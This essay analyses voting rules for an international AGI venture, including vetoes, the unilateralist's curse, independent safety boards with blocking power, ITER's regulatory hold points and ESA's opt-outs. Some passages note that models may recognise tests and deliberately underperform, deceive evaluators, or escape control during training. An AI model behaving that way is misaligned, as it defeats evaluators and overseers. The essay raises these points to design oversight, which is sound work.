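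The founders' condition would prevent this, since at least five other governments would have to agree with the United States, and four allies could block a decision. Intelsat's method of setting the threshold at the largest member's votes plus a margin would also work, however much equity carried votes. In 1964, the United States needed about a third of the votes it did not hold. If only the founders voted in Forethought's plan, the same proportion would mean that the United States needed the support of allies holding about 5 of the allies' 15 points.

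### Which decisions would need the allies

Forethought's list of major decisions includes deploying models and releasing their weights. It also includes choosing the company to develop AGI, setting the main constraints on how the AI should behave, transferring intellectual property to companies, excluding a would-be member, judging whether a non-member is in good standing, changing the treaty and enforcing the venture's agreements.

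The draft treaty requires a supermajority to adopt a responsible scaling policy, but not to approve individual training runs. Such a policy would normally set out the tests and safeguards a developer must have in place before it builds or uses more capable models. This resembles the IMF's practice of requiring more votes for a general rule than for its application. The allies could help set the conditions for larger runs, but the United States could then approve each run with its own majority.

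The allies' power to restrain training would depend on who decides whether a run meets the conditions. If that is an ordinary decision, the United States could settle a disputed safety test in its own favour. If it counts as enforcement, the allies would still need American votes to stop the run. A state that worries more about the creation of a dangerous model than about its release would need a stronger rule, such as requiring six founders to approve any run above a certain size.

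### Objections and replies

Forethought accepts the most obvious objection, that the United States would still run the venture. But it argues that American dominance is also the most likely outcome without an international project, and that the United States would not join on terms much less favourable to it. On this view, allies should weigh 15 percent of the equity and some blocking power against having no formal influence. The comparison is fair only if the checks would work in practice. Forethought also proposes to divide the encrypted weights among the founders and give each of them access to switches that could shut down the computers, though it doubts that the United States would tolerate the switches.

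The United States also might not accept even this much restraint. Forethought expects it to value shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets to American AI. Forethought concedes that many such threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed AGI was close. Intelsat is weak evidence here, because the United States decided to share its satellite system before its allies had put much pressure on it. It wanted to win support in developing countries during the Cold War, and a network it imposed alone would have done less to win that support.

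Most countries would have little or no influence. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the note, acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population but again replies that nothing fairer may be feasible. Other countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some models and the option to buy a larger stake. But only a country with more than 1 percent of the investment could sit on the board. Half of the reserved equity would be split equally between countries, which comes to less than 0.03 percent each if 190 qualify. Poorer states would receive some of the benefits but have almost no say in whether the venture released a model that could harm them.

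Allied consent could also make the venture slow. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, and worries that it could cause the venture to fall behind competitors or make mistakes that end in an AI takeover. It proposes leaving most decisions to a simple majority and funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The venture would then have a big enough lead to slow down when it needed to. That lead depends on the members keeping their promise not to train frontier models elsewhere.

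The plan has nothing like Intelsat's 60-day rule. A similar deadline could help with budgets and contracts, where delay wastes money. It would be much riskier for releasing weights, because a government still unconvinced after 60 days may have found a serious danger.

The note calls an international project "tentatively" desirable, says that many of its details are probably wrong, and reports no current plan to continue this line of research. Its footnotes express more hesitation than the first draft did. They now consider it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will solve the problem of making AI do what people intend because they have commercial reasons to. Both changes weaken the case for a joint venture, but they do not make any other voting rule a better choice if states decide to form one.

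## The case for letting every member block release

Under Forethought's plan, three of the nine founders could object to releasing a model's weights and still be outvoted. A stricter rule would let any single member stop a release. Its supporters can argue that released weights could harm a country that paid 1 percent of the costs as badly as one that paid half, so every member should have the same power to refuse. They can also argue that when any member of a group can act alone, the group tends to act too often, even if every member means well.

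### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported one or two dozen European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. One person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

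In the paper's model, several actors consider the same act, and each wants to go ahead only if the act would do more good than harm. None of them knows the act's true value, so each forms an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. If each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

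Suppose the errors in the actors' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the act's true value is −1. A single actor then mistakes the act for a beneficial one about 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50 percent, and with nine it is 79 percent. The estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

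The formula is also relevant to a vote on sharing weights among members. If each member had a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance of a wrongful release would be 20 percent if one member held a copy, 49 percent if three did, and 87 percent if nine did.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, looked for the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had laypeople play economic games. Everyone who could trigger a risky event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Participants often triggered the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more, so they usually acted too often. However, they disliked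 being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A venture of nine states would meet both conditions, so the formula may overstate the danger, although governments may not fear blame as individuals do.

### From the curse to a veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy, the first of which is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. If that fails, each actor can require a safety margin, because its own estimate of the action's value matters only when it is the highest. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but two actors should each wait for an estimate of 0.54, and four should each wait for about 1.

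The third remedy is to let somebody else decide. Actors can follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think that a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than others. When Bostrom and colleagues compared these methods for five actors, majority voting did nearly as well as knowing the true value. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so one wild error has little effect.

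None of these remedies gives every member a veto. The curse is a reason to prevent any member from forcing a release on the others. Supporters need a further premise to argue that any member should also be able to block a release: that a wrongful release would do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. With that premise, they can defend an asymmetric veto, under which any member may block a release but none may force one.

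The argument is strongest for weight release because any member with a copy can publish it alone, and nobody can take it back afterward. The unilateralist's curse does not arise in the same way for training or deployment, since the venture runs both on its own computers and no member can start them alone. A veto over them would only guard against mistakes by the majority, which the venture could often still correct. Blocking a release may also do relatively little harm. If the venture deploys the model itself, people lose only the extra benefits of having a copy, such as the ability to modify it.

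Another argument for a veto is that sharing evidence is sometimes dangerous in itself, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. Suppose one member's scientists discover that a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious. They could hardly prove this to eight other governments without spreading the method, so the member might lose a majority vote. A veto would let it block release without showing its evidence.

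The founders would also have to decide who gets a veto. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to obey a majority vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth from the vote. By the same reasoning, a member that refuses to accept other members' vetoes should receive neither a veto nor a copy of the weights. But Bostrom and colleagues warn against restricting votes to those able to act, since some may lack the ability precisely because they thought the act unwise. A member that turns down a copy because it considers the model dangerous should therefore keep its veto.

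A veto cannot restrain people outside the agreement. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it.

### Nine members and two kinds of error

Suppose a venture has nine members who err independently, and each correctly judges 80 percent of good releases and 80 percent of bad ones. If any member can block a release, a bad one passes only if all nine misjudge it, which has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. But the members would also block about 87 percent of good releases, because the chance that all nine judge a good release correctly is only 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent.

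The last column of the table compares the loss from a wrongful release with the loss from a wrongful block, and gives the range of ratios for which each rule has the lowest expected loss. These ranges apply when good and bad proposals are equally common.

| Votes needed | Bad release passes | Good release blocked | Cost ratio at which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 87% | 0.00005% | Below 1/16,384 |
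| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1/4 to 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 4 to 64 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% | 64 to 1,024 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.002% | 56% | 1,024 to 16,384 |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 0.00005% | 87% | Above 16,384 |

Moving from six of nine to unanimity lowers the chance of a wrongful release by about 0.307 percentage points and raises the chance of a wrongful block by about 78.0 points. Unanimity is therefore better only if a wrongful release does more than about 254 times as much harm as a wrongful block (78.0 ÷ 0.307).

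This comparison overstates the benefit of unanimity, because requiring seven or eight of the nine votes would already provide most of the protection. Suppose eight members vote yes and one votes no. Each yes multiplies the odds that the release is good by four, since a member is four times as likely to approve a good release as a bad one, and each no divides the odds by four. The odds are then 4⁷, or 16,384 to 1, in favour of release. A unanimity rule would still block it, which makes sense only if wrongly releasing would be more than 16,384 times as harmful as wrongly blocking.

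If a wrongful block cost $1 billion, requiring unanimity would be better than requiring six of nine votes once a wrongful release cost more than about $254 billion. It would be better than every lower threshold only if a wrongful release cost more than about $16 trillion. Harm on that scale is conceivable if a model could help someone start a pandemic. But the same argument can support more caution than its supporters want. If a wrongful release cost more than 262,144 times as much as a wrongful block, the members should refuse to release a model even when all nine think it safe.

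The ratios also depend on the share of proposals that are good. If nine in ten are good, perhaps because sponsors test their models carefully first, unanimity beats a six-of-nine threshold only when a wrongful release is at least about 2,300 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If only one in ten is good, 28 times as harmful is enough.

Supporters of the veto can reply that members may vote again on a release they have refused. If a sponsor brings the same proposal ten times and the members judge it afresh each time, the chance that a bad release passes at least once rises from 0.3 to 3.0 percent under six of nine, but is only about 0.0005 percent under unanimity. A good release has a 76 percent chance of passing under unanimity at least once. The ratio at which unanimity becomes a better rule than six of nine then falls from 254 to about 8, if delay does no harm. However, unanimity still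 needs a ratio of nearly 1,300 to beat eight of nine, and real governments would repeat many of their earlier mistakes when they voted again.

### The spoiler's curse

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which any member can block an act, so the most pessimistic one decides and the group acts too rarely. In the Norse myth they cite, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays. They also mention the vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. They call the two problems formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. In the nine-member example, switching from letting any member release a model to letting any member block it swaps the two error rates.

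Some critics doubt that acting alone is a problem. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle might not have improved history. People who defied their contemporaries have often brought progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most officials who could have leaked them presumably disagreed with him.

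Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They add that earlier generations may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have offset that deference. The historical question remains open, but even if most unilateral acts did good, that would only weakly support letting one government publish a dangerous model, because the worst outcome could outweigh many successes.

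### Shared errors

The nine-member example assumes that members make their mistakes independently. In practice, they would read the same research and might all rely on the venture's own safety tests. If those tests missed a danger, all nine members might miss it too, and none would veto the release.

Suppose each judgement is right 80 percent of the time, and that all nine members share a single judgement in one case out of ten and judge independently in the rest. Requiring unanimity then lets 2.0 percent of bad releases through, only slightly fewer than the 2.3 percent that pass when six of nine votes are enough. It blocks 80 percent of good releases, compared with 9.7 percent under the six-vote rule. Shared errors would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all nine members always judged alike, the chance that at least one would publish a dangerous model would be 20 percent, compared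 with 87 percent if they always judged independently.

But some shared errors make a veto more valuable. A model's danger might be so well hidden that only one or two members notice it. Suppose this is true of one bad release in ten, and each member then has a 70 percent chance of wrongly approving it. A six-of-nine rule then lets through 7.6 percent of all bad releases, while unanimity lets through only 0.4 percent. Unanimity beats six of nine once the cost ratio reaches about 11, and beats every lower threshold once it reaches about 19. Above a ratio of 33, even nine yes votes would not justify a release.

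The argument for the veto is stronger if its supporters expect deceptive models that fool most evaluators than if they expect scattered, random mistakes. Members would also be more likely to catch what others missed if they used different tests.

### Members that vote on interest

Members may also vote for reasons unrelated to danger. A state whose companies sell access to the model would lose money if anyone could run it for free. If one of the nine members always voted no, requiring six of nine votes would block 20 percent of good releases, and requiring unanimity would block all of them. A state that wanted free copies might always vote yes. Requiring six votes would then let through 1.0 percent of bad releases, while requiring unanimity would still stop almost all of them.

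Members might also become less willing to compromise once they had a veto. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg found that participants in a bargaining experiment were more likely to reject offers under unanimity than under majority rule, which led to more costly delay. A member could likewise refuse to approve a release until it won a concession on something else.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

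Even members that want only to avoid harm may have reason to vote against their own judgement. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how this could happen in a jury. Releasing a dangerous model corresponds to convicting an innocent person, since a unanimity rule is supposed to prevent both.

When conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, their evidence presumably points to guilt and may outweigh the juror's own. Feddersen explains in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that a juror who believes the defendant innocent may therefore not vote to acquit, in effect leaving the decision to the group. If several jurors reason this way, the jury can convict a defendant they privately believe innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that unanimity may lead to a high probability of both convicting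 the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

Suppose the nine members of the venture all consider a wrongful release 64 times as bad as a wrongful block, and one of them has an unfavourable test result. If it assumes that the other eight vote according to their own results, it will reason that its vote matters only when all eight results are favourable. The odds that the model is safe would then be 16,384 to 1, so it will vote yes. But if every member did this, no one could learn anything about the tests from a yes vote.

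In the voting model's equilibrium, no member can do better by changing its own behaviour. In this example, each member with an unfavourable result votes yes two times in seven. A member therefore approves a dangerous AI model with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, and all nine approve it with probability (3/7)⁹, or 0.05 percent, which is almost a thousand times the chance under honest voting. The members also block 75 percent of good releases. With honest votes, a threshold of seven of nine would approve 0.03 percent of dangerous models and block 26 percent of good releases. At this weighting of the two errors, no member would gain under that threshold by voting against its own result.

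Adding members would not solve the problem. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not approach zero as the jury grows. With the same figures as before, the chance of a wrongful release would rise slightly with the number of members, towards 0.06 percent.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. They could account for both individual and group votes with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they have more to lose. One plausible reason for the result is that under unanimity a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. The finding supports using a veto to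 prevent wrongful releases, but it does not show that this protection is worth losing the good releases that members would block.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding two features of real trials, communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Members of an AI venture could similarly compare test results before voting, and a refusal could lead to more tests and another vote. If they all had the same aims and reported their results honestly, they would usually reach the same conclusion, and the voting rule would make little difference. A veto matters more when members conceal evidence, distrust each other's tests or disagree about how much harm is acceptable. The jury models apply less well to those situations because they assume that everyone wants the same verdict.

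### Measuring the costs and the errors

Whether every member should be able to block a release depends mainly on how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful block, and on how independent the members' judgements are. To estimate the first, the venture could compare the harm a model might do if anyone could run it with the benefits people would lose if they could use it only through the venture's computers. A veto might be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but needlessly strict for one that translates documents.

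The venture could measure how independent its members' evaluations are before it had to make a dangerous decision. It could hide flaws in test models and ask each of the nine members' evaluation teams to look for them without seeing the others' results. If most teams missed the same flaws but one or two found them, a veto for every member would be well justified. If the teams missed different flaws, a threshold of seven or eight votes would provide nearly as much protection and block far fewer good releases. If all nine teams missed the same flaws, none of these voting rules would help, and the members would need better tests.

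## The case for an independent safety board with blocking power

However good the safety tests are, a state with a veto over an AI model can ignore the results and offer to drop its objection in return for a trade deal or a larger share of the venture's computing time. Supporters of an independent safety board therefore argue that the veto should belong to experts who represent no state and have nothing to gain by trading it. The board would judge whether a training run, deployment or release was safe enough, and the member states would decide everything else.

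A board of a few experts with security clearance could also examine evidence too dangerous to show to nine governments, such as a model's instructions for making a virus more infectious. And a state that wanted to block every release to protect its own companies could no longer do so alone.

However, nine national teams may catch dangers that a single board would miss. This is a reason to keep the members' votes and require the board's consent as well.

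### Four degrees of power

Founders could limit the board to giving advice, let the members override its veto, make its veto final, or require the consent of both the board and the members. The table lists arrangements that would suit each power.

| Board's power | Who appoints the experts | Who sees the evidence | If the board objects and the members want to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The members | The board, which reports to the members | The members proceed |
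| Veto with override | The members, for fixed terms | The board sees everything, and the members see enough to judge its objection | The proposal fails unless a larger majority than usual supports it |
| Final veto | The members, from an outside body's list | The board, which gives the members its reasons | The proposal fails until the board withdraws its objection |
| Double consent | The members, from an outside body's list | Both, except for the most dangerous details | The proposal fails, and it also fails if the board has not yet decided |

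A final veto and double consent differ mainly in what happens when the board does nothing. The venture can go ahead under a final veto, but under double consent it has to wait for the board's approval, so missing test results or an overworked staff are enough to hold up a release.

Overriding the board must take more votes than ordinary approval. If two-thirds of the votes can both approve a release and overrule the board, the states that passed a proposal can pass it again. In the earlier example of five members with 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 votes, suppose approval takes two-thirds and an override takes 85 percent. Nine of the 32 combinations of votes pass a proposal that the board supports, but only four pass one that it opposes. The board's objection therefore works like a higher threshold, and it holds only if A, B or two of the smaller members agree with it. Those states could then sell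 their votes, which the board was supposed to prevent.

An override could also let the leading state decide alone. If voting in Forethought's plan were limited to the founders, the United States would have 78 percent of the votes and could overrule the board by itself at a 75 percent threshold.

### What published designs propose

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European venture expected to cost €30–35 billion over three years. Its Scaling and Deployment Board would consist of independent experts whom the venture's executive director could not command. A board of government representatives would appoint them at staggered intervals. The experts would advise on larger training programmes and on the spread of models. They would also help write the safety framework, which sets security and deployment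 standards for increasingly capable models, and audit whether the staff followed it.

The government representatives would have final approval over the safety framework and any significant step in scaling or dissemination. Major decisions would need a supermajority of votes weighted partly by investment. Petropoulos and colleagues call the experts' recommendations advisory, but they also describe the representatives as approving decisions "proposed by" the Scaling and Deployment Board. If only the board could propose these decisions, its experts could block a training run by not proposing it. The blueprint does not give them this exclusive right, and it states that the member countries would keep ultimate control.

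Petropoulos and colleagues deliberately chose politicians over experts. They argue that AI is becoming geopolitical, and that a board that looked politically neutral would invite governments to influence it covertly. Their proposal does allow stronger checks later. Another expert board would draft a plan for changing how the venture governs itself when AI passes certain thresholds, such as a large increase in the stakes of releasing a model. The plan could turn the Scaling and Deployment Board's advice into a veto, but only if the government representatives and the executive director approved it.

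*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an act of Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse training at a new scale and the use of new models for research inside the project. The experts would have the same access to staff, information and data centres as contractors on the site. The US government alone would run the project, so the design does not have to satisfy other countries.

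The project would pause at several checkpoints, including before training, after the main phase of training and before any internal use. At each one, the technical staff would present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough). The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule requires four votes, so two experts could stop a training run.

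Hastings-Woodhouse proposes binding powers partly because earlier American boards lacked them. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which only advised the President on nuclear matters. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, can demand access and require the Department of Energy to reply to its recommendations, but the department may reject those recommendations. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding policy on reactor safety. The President nominates the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's five members and the Senate confirms them, but no more than three may belong to one party. An AI venture could adapt this limit by capping how many of its board's experts come from one country.

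*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a supervisor inside each AI company with power to halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. A disagreement would go to a senior manager, then to the company's directors and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Companies would have the right to a fast appeal, and only the independent body could extend an emergency stop.

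Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that the independent body would judge companies' public statements about who holds control, and would not act as a regulator or evaluate models. This leaves a gap in the proposal, because such a body would be poorly equipped to decide whether a dangerous training run should stay halted. For now, the paper asks companies only to publish information, and leaves the stop power to later contracts and laws. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

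Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want research institutions to be able to veto the transfer or deployment of AI for military purposes. Set thresholds, such as a credible risk that a weapons programme will use the research, would trigger the veto, which could be appealed. They would give binding votes to people from the communities that such systems harm, because technical experts alone may overlook those harms. Their mathematical model adds little support because it assumes that a veto works. It treats only 13 percent of responsibility as enforceable when the chain of decisions has six actors, but sets the figure to 100 percent whenever a veto exists.

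### ITER's hold point

ITER, the seven-member fusion project, provides better evidence. It cannot take certain steps without the consent of a regulator that its members cannot outvote. ITER is building a tokamak reactor in southern France, and a French decree of November 2012 authorised the site as a nuclear installation. A year later the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, set hold points, stages at which construction must stop until ASN has accepted the builders' evidence.

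On 1 February 2021 ITER applied to start assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, the vacuum enclosure that surrounds it. The regulator had one year to decide. It refused on 25 January 2022 and gave its reasons in a letter, ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022):

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons than the design limit allowed.
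- Its radiation maps did not show that it could keep workers' exposure under control.
- It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the structure that supports the tokamak.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight and known faults, such as a gap between the foundation slab and some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion fuel, had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding might not work.

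The regulator also urged ITER not to make hard-to-reverse changes to the faulty sections, so that it could still repair them. It recommended a thorough design review, with outside help, before ITER applied again.

*Physics Today* described the refusal as an order to halt assembly (*Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear*). ITER's head of safety, Perrier, called hold points a normal part of licensing and wrote that the schedule had not suffered so far (*Tokamak assembly hold point*, 2022). He wrote that ITER could still place the first two sections in the pit but could not weld them together, a step it considered irreversible. ITER lowered the first module, a vessel section with magnets and a thermal shield, into the pit in May 2022.

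Late that year ITER announced that it had found manufacturing defects in the vessel sections and corrosion in the thermal shields. Inspectors had also found what ASN called a lack of safety culture in how ITER handled some manufacturing faults, including incorrect dimensions. The ITER Organization had to take the module back out of the pit to repair the shield's cooling pipes. Assembly restarted in September 2024, according to *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, by ITER's director-general (Barabaschi, 2025).

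The corrosion was not among the regulator's reasons for refusing. A hold point can therefore protect a project from undiscovered defects by postponing an irreversible step. But the second module was still months from completion when the regulator refused, so ITER might have discovered the corrosion before welding even without the refusal. The delay caused by the refusal is also hard to estimate, because the defects would have interrupted assembly anyway.

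At the end of 2025 the hold point was still in force, and ITER needed authorisation from ASNR, ASN's successor, before it could begin assembling the vacuum vessel. ASN had expected a new application in 2026. Meanwhile ITER continued with reversible steps, and by the end of July 2026 it had placed six of the nine modules in the pit, almost six months ahead of its revised schedule, according to the ITER Organization (2026).

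ITER shows that states will build an expensive machine together even when an outside body has the power to block it. However, that body is an agency of the host country, France, and its power comes from French law. An international board would need to get similar power from the venture's treaty or from the laws of the state where the computers are located.

### Boards and evaluators at AI companies

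AI companies have set up their own safety boards, but these have less independence or less force. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then acknowledged that it had run small tests without prior review. Microsoft had both the model and the servers, so nothing physically prevented it from skipping the board.

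Since September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of company directors, has been able to delay a release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined in 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever used this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would regard the power as unproven until someone had used it or tested it in front of independent observers.

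In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did the same. These embedded evaluators could discover problems much earlier than outsiders who test a finished model. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the plan lacks three things that make bank supervision work: funding that the supervised company does not control, escalating warnings, and the power to act when those warnings run out. They found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

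On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's directors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor cannot use it to force a company to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Of the four forms of board power, both the accord and the embedded evaluators come closest to advice only.

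### Who controls the board

The members could capture the board through appointments. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, so if all the equity carried votes and a simple majority chose the experts, the United States could choose every one. Staggered terms would only slow this down. If one of five seats came up each year, a state that controlled appointments would have chosen a majority of the board within three years.

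Requiring broad agreement on each appointment would prevent this but create another way to block decisions. The United States refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. Under double consent, a state could stop all training by leaving seats empty. The founders could avoid this by letting experts serve until their successors take office, although a state that liked the current board would then have a reason to delay replacing it.

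Funders can also influence a safety board. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company, to argue that all supervised companies should pay into a common fund. They suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20 percent of the money for their proposed independent body. A similar cap in an AI venture would stop the largest contributor from threatening to withhold most of the board's budget, but the other members would have to pay more than their usual share. The host state might also influence the board by refusing security clearances to experts it disliked.

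Even an independent board may hesitate to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and taken many lesser measures, but it had not used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the supervisor record its decisions not to act, so that others can review them. Double consent would also help, because the board would have to approve each step explicitly and could not avoid responsibility by staying silent.

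### Incomplete information

A model's developers usually know more about it than the people who check it. The developers choose which results to record, and they understand the system well enough to make a weak result look better. Experts who can interpret the evidence may have worked for the same developers or hope to work for them.

ITER's regulator put the burden of proof on the builders. It could refuse approval because their file was incomplete, without having to show that the tokamak was dangerous. A board with the same rule would give the venture's staff a reason to disclose their results, because withholding them would delay approval.

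This works only if the experts can tell that something is missing. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise when it is being tested and deliberately perform badly. The staff could then submit every result in good faith and still mislead the board. Even people with full access may be slow to understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026, but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The board would need its own staff and computers to run tests that the developers had not designed, and its members would need to know something about how earlier models had deceived their evaluators.

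### Mandate and caution

Critics can object that unelected experts should not be able to stop a project that elected governments have chosen and paid for. Hastings-Woodhouse replies by limiting the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaving strategy and diplomacy to politicians. But how much risk to accept is both a political and a technical question. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and no experiment can prove that this is the right limit.

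The venture's members could set the acceptable level of risk by supermajority, and the experts on the board could judge whether a model met it. Governments would be answerable for the limit but could not pretend that a dangerous model complied with it. The members might still relax the limit whenever the board refused a model they wanted, so the founders should not let changes apply to proposals the board is already considering.

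The experts may also be too cautious. The public would blame them for a disaster but would probably never hear about a medical discovery they had delayed, so a board whose members feared for their reputations might approve very little. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, and that a strict standard would therefore probably lead to pauses.

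ITER similarly could not complete the safety case for the whole project, because later phases depended on what scientists would learn from earlier ones. Its new plan, as ASN described it, divides the work into phases and adds another hold point. In April 2026 the regulator also exempted the vacuum vessel from rules for pressure equipment, which did not suit it because magnetic forces affect its design more than coolant pressure does, according to ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026).

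An AI board could likewise approve a training run without approving deployment, then let a few hundred people use the model before allowing millions to. Each step would provide evidence for the next. A fusion reactor cannot do much harm before anyone switches it on, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI model might escape human control before its developers finish training it. If the board feared this, it would have to decide on the training run before the most useful evidence existed.

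### States that ignore the board

A safety board has no police force to enforce its decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a contract would be least likely to restrain an AI company in the most important cases, because a company facing the loss of years of work could withdraw or move the project to another country. A government could do the same, and it could also change its own laws. A leading state might accept a veto of a minor model but defy one that it thought would deprive it of a lead over a rival.

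Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, insurers and investors should deal only with supervised companies. The members of a venture could similarly agree in advance to withhold chips, staff and money from any state that went ahead without the board's approval. This threat would work best against a state that depended on the others, and would do little to deter one that supplied most of the computers itself.

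The founders could also make the board's approval technically necessary. If the venture encrypted its stored weights and gave the board one of the keys needed to decrypt them, no member could start a stored model without the board's consent. But the key would offer no protection once the model was running unencrypted on computers that a member controlled, so the board would have to withhold consent until it was satisfied with the security of those computers as well as with the model.

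## The case for opting out instead of blocking, as in the European Space Agency

An independent board, like a state with a veto, can stop a project for everyone. A venture could instead let members that dislike a project stay out and keep their money while the others proceed. The European Union lets some members go ahead without the rest in certain fields, and the European Space Agency (ESA), which has 23 member states, funds most of its work through projects that members can choose not to join.

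Supporters can argue that opting out removes most of the reasons for wanting a veto. A state has less cause to block a project it doesn't have to pay for, and it can't demand concessions in return for its consent if the others don't need that consent. Optional projects could therefore protect members from each other's decisions without slowing decisions down, as long as each project affects only the states that join it.

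### How ESA divides its work

The rules are in ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), a later edition of the treaty the founders signed in 1975. Under Article V, every member takes part in the mandatory activities, which include technological research, studies of future projects and a science programme with its own satellites. According to ESA's *Funding*, the optional programmes cover Earth observation, telecommunications, navigation, rockets and the International Space Station.

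A member takes part in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested. Under Annex III, it has three months to do so after the Council, on which all members sit, accepts the programme.

Article XIII bases payments for mandatory activities on national income, and no state has to pay more than 25 percent of the total. The same method applies to optional programmes unless all the participants agree on another. In practice, each state decides how much to offer.

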